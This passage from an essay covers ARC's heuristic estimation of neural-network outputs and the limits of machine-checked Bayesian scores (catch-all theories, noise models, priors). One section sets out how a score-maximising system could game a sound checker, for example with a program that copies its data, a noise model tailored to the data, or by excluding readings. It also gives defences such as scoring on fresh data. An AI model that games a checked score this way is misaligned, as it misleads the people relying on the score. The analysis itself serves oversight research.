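Christiano and colleagues reply that an estimate is still a reasonable belief if nobody selected the arguments to mislead. If somebody did, a user should take the selection into account. For example, when a prover was trying to get the highest estimate possible, the lack of a stronger argument is itself evidence. But the estimator receives only the arguments, with no information about how they were chosen. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that the worst failures occur only for "poorly behaved" quantities, but they concede that their goal would be impossible if subtler selection could distort estimates of arbitrary quantities.

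### Asking the question afterwards

In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* replaced the six requirements with a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every neural network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network's description, that lets an estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time.

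The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces its answer from the network's structure. Suppose we estimate from a heuristic argument that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct the average for those hundred inputs and leave it close to 0 until someone explained why the other inputs should behave the same way. ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", which is a problem for anyone who wants to write a checker.

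A dishonest or lazy explainer could simply state the answer. ARC's fix is to ask a random question after the explanation is complete. For a large formula, the question might be how many solutions begin with a particular pattern of values, chosen from too many patterns to list. The verifier in the sum-check protocol holds back its challenges for the same reason. But ARC's principle requires accuracy only on average over the questions. An explanation could meet that standard and still be badly wrong about one question, such as the score of one theory on the actual data.

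### Estimates from a network's weights

ARC studies heuristic arguments in order to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. If a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with probability one in a million, its probability is 10^−18. Measuring that directly by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew about the three failures could estimate each one separately with about three million runs in total.

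The same applies to marginal likelihoods, which are often tiny. In the earlier example with 100 latent variables, random sampling almost certainly misses the one combination that explains the data. An argument based on the program's text could give the correct estimate of about 2^−100, because all 100 values have to match. Unlike a lower bound, this would be a guess at the score itself, so people could use it to compare rival theories.

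Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested a version of cumulant propagation on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method starts from the known input distribution and calculates averages and correlations layer by layer, without running the network on any input. It tracks every correlation up to a fixed order and some summaries of higher ones, so no prover chooses which to include. The team compared the method's estimates with averages from about 17 billion samples.

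For networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order correlations, the highest order tested. The team proved that for a fixed number of layers and a suitable level of accuracy, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the number of neurons per layer, though the proof covers only networks whose neurons apply polynomials.

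The method did especially well on rare events. The team tested how well each method could estimate the probability that one value in a four-layer network exceeds a threshold, allowing each about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples take. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The new method's typical error was under 30 percent even at probabilities a hundred times lower. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the reductions don't translate directly into hours saved because a small share of the operations takes most of the running time in the current code.

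Similar ideas work for random formulas like the one with 80 clauses. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods for counting their solutions that are competitive with sampling. Belief propagation is an established method that passes estimates back and forth between variables and clauses. *Belief Propagation on the random k-SAT model* (Coja-Oghlan, Müller and Ravelomanana, 2020) proves that it approximates a weighted count well for random formulas if distant variables are not too strongly correlated.

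All these results concern random networks or formulas. The theorem by Wu and colleagues bounds the average error over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for any particular network. Training gives a network structure that the method doesn't check for, and an adversary could choose weights that make its estimates inaccurate. When the team used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because of this structure. ARC's post, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the next step, extending it to trained networks, will be much harder.

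ARC's plan for that step is to build the explanation during training, alongside the network. An untrusted AI system that submits a finished theory with an argument for its score poses a different problem, because the checker sees only the result. The research notes *Mechanistic Probability Estimation* state a conjecture that fits this case better. For formulas with three-literal clauses, one program would measure the quality of a supplied explanation and another would use the explanation to estimate the count. The first program would do much of a checker's job, but its existence is still only conjectured. ARC has opened the easier problem of estimation on random networks to outsiders. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, by Hilton, Christiano and Wu, offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates.

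### Does a general estimator exist?

The case for a general estimator rests largely on experience in mathematics. After sampling from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they have no formal rules to limit their bias.

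Confident heuristic estimates can also be wrong. Treating cubes as randomly scattered numbers gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but it has none. The estimate ignores an equation that turns any solution into further ones, so the possible solutions are far from independent. The same method correctly predicts solutions to a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, but a solution published in 1988 disproved this.

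Wu and colleagues go further and conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it is given the history of how the quantities involved were selected or trained. If so, one could predict how often one chess program beats another without having them play. They call this conjecture bold, and it is hard to see how anyone would test it in general.

Some sceptics doubt that anyone could find the explanations, even if they exist. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses the need for a training objective that makes the right trade-offs between arguments, such as when to list separate facts and when to compress them into one principle. It also replies that one could raise the same objection to ordinary training. A network has too few parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, pears fall and so on, yet training produces networks that handle such facts. *Steelmanning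 heuristic arguments*, which describes itself as a "nuanced 'I was wrong' post", is by another vocal critic, who wrote it after spending about three months at ARC.

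## Why a checked probability assures less than a checked proof

Heuristic arguments leave the score itself uncertain. Suppose that exact counting took little computation, that upper bounds were as easy to prove as lower ones, and that a small, bug-free program could confirm the marginal likelihood of any theory on any data. A scientist with a checked score would still know less than a mathematician with a checked proof. The arithmetic would be right, but people use a score to decide what to believe, and that decision also depends on things the checker doesn't examine.

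### Conclusions that expire

A valid proof stays valid whatever people learn later. If a theorem follows from certain axioms, it also follows from those axioms plus any new ones, which the proof need not use. New data, however, can change which theory the probabilities favour. After eight heads in ten tosses, the data favour an unknown bias over a fair coin by 2.07 to 1. If the next ten tosses include only two heads, the fair-coin theory scores 1/1,048,576 on all twenty tosses and the unknown-bias theory 1/3,879,876, so the data now favour the fair coin by 3.7 to 1.

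The first certificate is still correct, because 1/495 will always be the score for that program and that list of ten tosses. But it is no longer a good reason to think that the coin is biased. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* describes the standard model of learning, in which someone who learns a fact replaces their old probabilities with the old probabilities conditional on that fact. A posterior is therefore right only for people whose evidence is exactly the evidence in the calculation, whereas a theorem holds for everyone who accepts the axioms.

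New evidence can change the verdict even if the ten recorded tosses stay the same. For example, we might learn that the person tossing the coin left some tails off the list.

A certificate for a probability therefore has to state what went into it, and that list can be long. *Vindication*, by the philosopher Abner Shimony, labels a likelihood with the data, the hypothesis, the auxiliary assumptions, the person making the judgement and that person's background information. A checker can confirm that a calculation used the listed data and assumptions, but not that the list is complete. It helps if someone publishes the full data set before any scoring starts, because a checker can then detect a toss missing from the calculation, though not one that nobody recorded.

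### Theories nobody has thought of

The posterior probability of a theory is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of the same product over all theories. In remarks from 1962, reposted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard objected that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. The usual response is to add a catch-all hypothesis that covers every theory not on the list. The catch-all also needs a prior and a likelihood, but nobody can calculate the probability of eight heads in ten tosses under "some theory not yet thought of".

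In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), the philosopher Wesley Salmon calls this likelihood "totally intractable", because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science. The prior is hardly easier to estimate. Shimony held that any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a high enough prior to have a chance of beating its rivals. But according to Salmon, he also wanted these priors to be fairly low, to leave a lot of probability for the catch-all, because the right theory has so often been one that nobody had yet conceived.

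Even a small prior for the catch-all can change the posterior substantially. Suppose the fair-coin and unknown-bias theories each get a prior of 0.495, and the catch-all gets 0.01. If the unlisted theories give the ten tosses a probability of zero, the unknown-bias theory has a posterior of 0.67. If one unlisted theory predicted the exact sequence and gets the whole 0.01, that posterior falls to 0.09. Few people would believe such a theory, but a checker can't confirm that judgement, because it concerns theories nobody has stated.

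*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) gives a more striking example. Someone tossed coins to decide how to fill an urn with 10^15 balls. With probability 1/2, all the balls but one are marked A, with probability 1/4 all but one are marked B, and so on through the alphabet. The remaining ball is always marked Z, so under the last theory, which has a prior of about 1 in 67 million, every ball is marked Z.

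Someone draws a Z ball. The probability of the first theory should fall from 1/2 to about 1 in 30 million, because the last theory is now almost certain. (The paper gives 3 in 10 million, ten times what its figures imply.) But if someone had dropped the last theory as too improbable to matter, the first theory's probability would stay at 1/2.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that we can safely ignore unknown theories only if we are certain that none of them explains the data, or if at least one known theory gives the data a reasonably high probability. Detailed data rarely meet the second condition, because every theory gives a long list of exact readings a tiny probability.

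Salmon avoids the problem by comparing only two theories at a time, so that the catch-all cancels out of the posterior odds. This suits a checker well because the ratio of 2.07 to 1 stays correct however many rivals are proposed later. The drawback, as Salmon acknowledges, is that the odds can be used only to compare theories, not to evaluate one on its own.

His history of optics shows how much that leaves out. For most of the nineteenth century, the wave theory of light had a better record than the particle theory, but neither could explain why certain gases absorb light at precise wavelengths. The explanation came with the physics that replaced both. A certified ratio would have favoured the wave theory, with good reason, but it would not have indicated that both theories were inadequate.

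Ratios are also not enough when someone has to act. The guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal needs the probability that an action causes harm, including harm by mechanisms that no one has listed.

The philosopher John Earman considered treating the catch-all as a reserve of probability from which each new theory gets its prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which becomes a separate hypothesis about a patient's symptoms. Earman was not satisfied with this approach, partly because later theories get smaller and smaller priors. If the reserve starts at 1/2 and each new theory gets half of what remains, the tenth starts with a prior of 1/2048 just because people thought of it late.

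### Five measurements and two kinds of noise

The likelihood of a fully stated theory can also be in doubt. Suppose theory A predicts that a quantity is 0 and theory B predicts that it is 1. An instrument measures it five times and reads 0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0.0 and 6.0. Neither theory gives these readings a probability until somebody adds a noise model, which describes how far readings tend to be from the true value.

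The usual choice is Gaussian noise, the bell curve. With a standard deviation of 1, the density of an error d is proportional to e^(−d²/2), and errors of 5 or more occur about once in 1.7 million readings. Cauchy noise has a similar hump in the middle but much heavier tails. Its density is proportional to 1/(1 + d²), and about one reading in eight is off by 5 or more. The table shows how many times as probable each reading is under B as under A:

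| Reading | Gaussian noise | Cauchy noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 0.0 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 6.0 | 245 | 1.42 |
| All five | 37 | 0.11 |

The readings favour B by about 37 to 1 if the noise is Gaussian, but favour A by about 9 to 1 if it is Cauchy. The first four readings favour A in both cases, so B's lead under Gaussian noise comes entirely from the last one. Under Gaussian noise, an error of 5 is very improbable and an error of 6 is 245 times less probable than that, whereas under Cauchy noise the two are almost equally likely.

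A checker would accept both calculations, because both are correct. Lean's kernel also accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement, but the author can at least compare the statement with what they meant. That comparison isn't enough for a noise model, because the right model depends on how the instrument behaves, and a scientist who means to specify Gaussian noise may be wrong about the instrument.

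Gaussian noise of any width favours B, because the result depends only on the readings' average, which is 1.22.

More data may not help either. Suppose A is true and the noise is Cauchy. The average of any number of Cauchy readings is as erratic as a single reading, so it will be above 0.5 about 35 percent of the time. In those cases, someone who assumes Gaussian noise will conclude that B is right, and with a million readings the odds they calculate in favour of B will usually be enormous.

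Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, consider the case where every available theory is false. As data accumulate, the posterior usually concentrates on the theories closest to the real distribution of the data, as measured by likelihood. These theories may have the wrong values for the quantities the scientist cares about, and may not even predict best.

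Astronomers had a similar problem long before probabilistic programming. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year, but the best observers saw no shift. As Salmon explains, the likelihood of that observation under Copernicus's theory depended on how far away the stars were. It was near zero if they were close and near one if they were extremely distant, and before Newton nobody had a reasonable way to decide which was the case.

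### Criticising the noise model

Gelman and Shalizi reject the idea that data analysis ends with a posterior, and they recommend posterior predictive checks, which compare the real data with simulations from the fitted model. These checks work very well for the five readings. Under B with Gaussian noise, only about one simulated experiment in 350,000 would contain an error as large as 5, and the fit is even worse under A. Under A with Cauchy noise, about 43 percent of experiments would contain a reading at least as far out as 6.0.

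The check needs no rival noise model, so it avoids part of the catch-all problem. It can show that every theory on the list is bad before anyone has a better one. A small program could also confirm a figure such as one in 350,000, since that figure is another probability under a stated model.

Once somebody suggests the Cauchy alternative, the ordinary score shows the problem too. With equal priors for the four combinations of theory and noise, the readings favour Cauchy noise by about 16,000 to 1 and still favour A over B by 9 to 1.

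Gelman and Shalizi describe how Gelman and his colleagues modelled the effect of income on voting in the United States. They first assumed the same effect in every state, but graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect vary by state, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that any of their models was true.

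However, someone has to choose what to test for. The Cauchy model passes a test for outliers but fails a test for how tightly the other readings cluster. Under A with Cauchy noise, four of the five readings would fall within 0.2 of the prediction only about once in 900 experiments. That failure turns out to be harmless, because A still wins if the Cauchy curve is ten times narrower, by about a million to one instead of nine to one.

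Gelman and Shalizi sensibly want tests for errors that would spoil a particular inference, but a checker can't determine which errors those are. Statisticians also dispute whether this kind of check has enough power to find problems. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) notes that Gelman regards his philosophy as underdeveloped.

A noise model can also pass every test on the data and still give the wrong answer. Suppose the instrument reads about 1 too low five times out of six and about 5 too high the rest of the time, with a Gaussian spread of 1 around each. The errors average zero. If B is true, most readings will be near 0 and a few near 6, as they are in the data. With this noise, B is favored over A by about 13 to 1, and the readings are nearly ten times as probable under B as under A with Cauchy noise.

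Most people would dismiss this as contrived because someone obviously built it around the data, but that objection concerns the prior, and five readings can't supply a prior. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge the general difficulty in a footnote, noting that a prior has observable consequences only in combination with a likelihood, and vice versa.

### Optimising a checked score

A system that searches for high scores would tend to select the lopsided noise model, because it raises the score tenfold. Unlike the attacks on Lean's kernel, selecting it requires no bug in the checker, so better testing and more kernels won't prevent it.

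Karwowski and colleagues closed off one kind of cheating by requiring that each program define a proper probability distribution over the data. Here is a program that obeys all their rules:

```
observe toss 1 from Coin(0.999)    # it was heads
observe toss 2 from Coin(0.999)    # it was heads
observe toss 3 from Coin(0.001)    # it was tails
...                                # and so on for all ten
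```

The theory that copies the observed tosses gives that sequence a probability of 0.99, and its probabilities for all 1,024 possible sequences add up to 1. The probability it gives the observed sequence is about 490 times the one given by the unknown-bias theory.

A prior that halves with every bit of program length removes the advantage. Recording ten tosses takes about ten bits, which lowers the program's prior by a factor of 1,024, so the program ends up no better than the fair coin. But the length depends on the language. If the system can add commands to the language, it can define this sequence as a single short command. Switching between general-purpose languages lengthens a program by at most the length of a translator. This limit offers little protection because a translator can take thousands of bits, and just 20 extra bits reduce the prior by a factor of about a million.

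The system may also influence which data are used. If it excludes the 6.0 reading as an instrument fault, the Gaussian result changes from 37 to 1 for B to nearly 7 to 1 for A. People often have good reasons to exclude faulty readings, so a checker can't simply forbid it.

The best defence is to score theories on data that the system hasn't seen. The program that copied ten tosses would score terribly on the next ten. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if a program defines a proper distribution, its average log score on fresh data equals a constant minus its distance from the real distribution (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two match). A search that only tries to maximize this score therefore has the same goal as one that tries to find the real distribution.

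This defence is strong where it applies, but it requires people to fix the language, the priors and the rules for excluding data in advance, and to have fresh data. Fresh data can be hard to get: cosmologists have only one Universe to observe, and a language model may already have read the published data.

There is little evidence yet on how well such rules hold up. Karwowski and colleagues ran a lighter version of their SafeStan checks during 12 training steps. The checks penalised eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned a forbidden construct. So few violations are weak evidence of what a longer and harder search would find. The team also leaves open attacks through numerical overflow or failures of the inference software. Certified bounds on the score could block those attacks, but not one that relies on a well-chosen prior.

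### Mathematics has assumptions too

Proofs are also conditional. A Lean theorem depends on its axioms and on a formal statement that somebody chose, sometimes badly. On this view, a checked score is another theorem, with the program and the data in place of the axioms.

This is logically correct. Lean's kernel could check that the coin program gives its data a probability of 1/495. But in practice the assumptions play a different role. All of mathlib uses the same few axioms, so people can examine them once, while every scientific theory brings its own priors and noise model. Mathematicians who give up an axiom usually lose some theorems without becoming able to prove their negations, whereas changing the noise model made the losing theory win.

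A better argument for explicit programs is that people can dispute their assumptions one at a time. Shimony describes two investigators who disagree about a likelihood because one suspects a biased sample. If both want the truth, they can run a separate investigation of the suspected bias, after which their likelihoods will often be close. For the five readings, they could point the instrument at something known to be exactly 0. A few dozen readings would be enough to tell whether the lopsided noise model was right after all, in which case most would be near −1.

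This works when the assumptions are few and someone can test each one separately. It works less well for a prior over theories, which no calibration run can measure. Shimony also concedes that a bias may remain after both investigators are satisfied that there is none. He answers that we can't let a suspicion too vague to check undermine every result, because inquiry would then stop. That is a good reason to carry on, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is free of bias. A kernel's acceptance of a proof doesn't depend on what anyone suspected.

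Checking a score removes one source of error, and how much this helps depends on how large the others are. If the noise model has a 20 percent chance of being badly wrong and the calculation has a 5 percent chance, and the two are independent, checking the calculation only reduces the chance of a serious error from 24 to 20 percent. For large theories, though, the calculation can be the bigger problem. Changing the noise model moved the comparison between A and B by 5.8 nats, while one of the common estimators that Grosse and colleagues tested was off by more than 1,000 nats.

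Checking also narrows the possible causes of a disagreement. When two groups' uncertified scores differ, each group can keep blaming the other's software. If both scores have passed the same checker, the groups must have used different data or different assumptions, and they can find the difference by comparing the two programs line by line.
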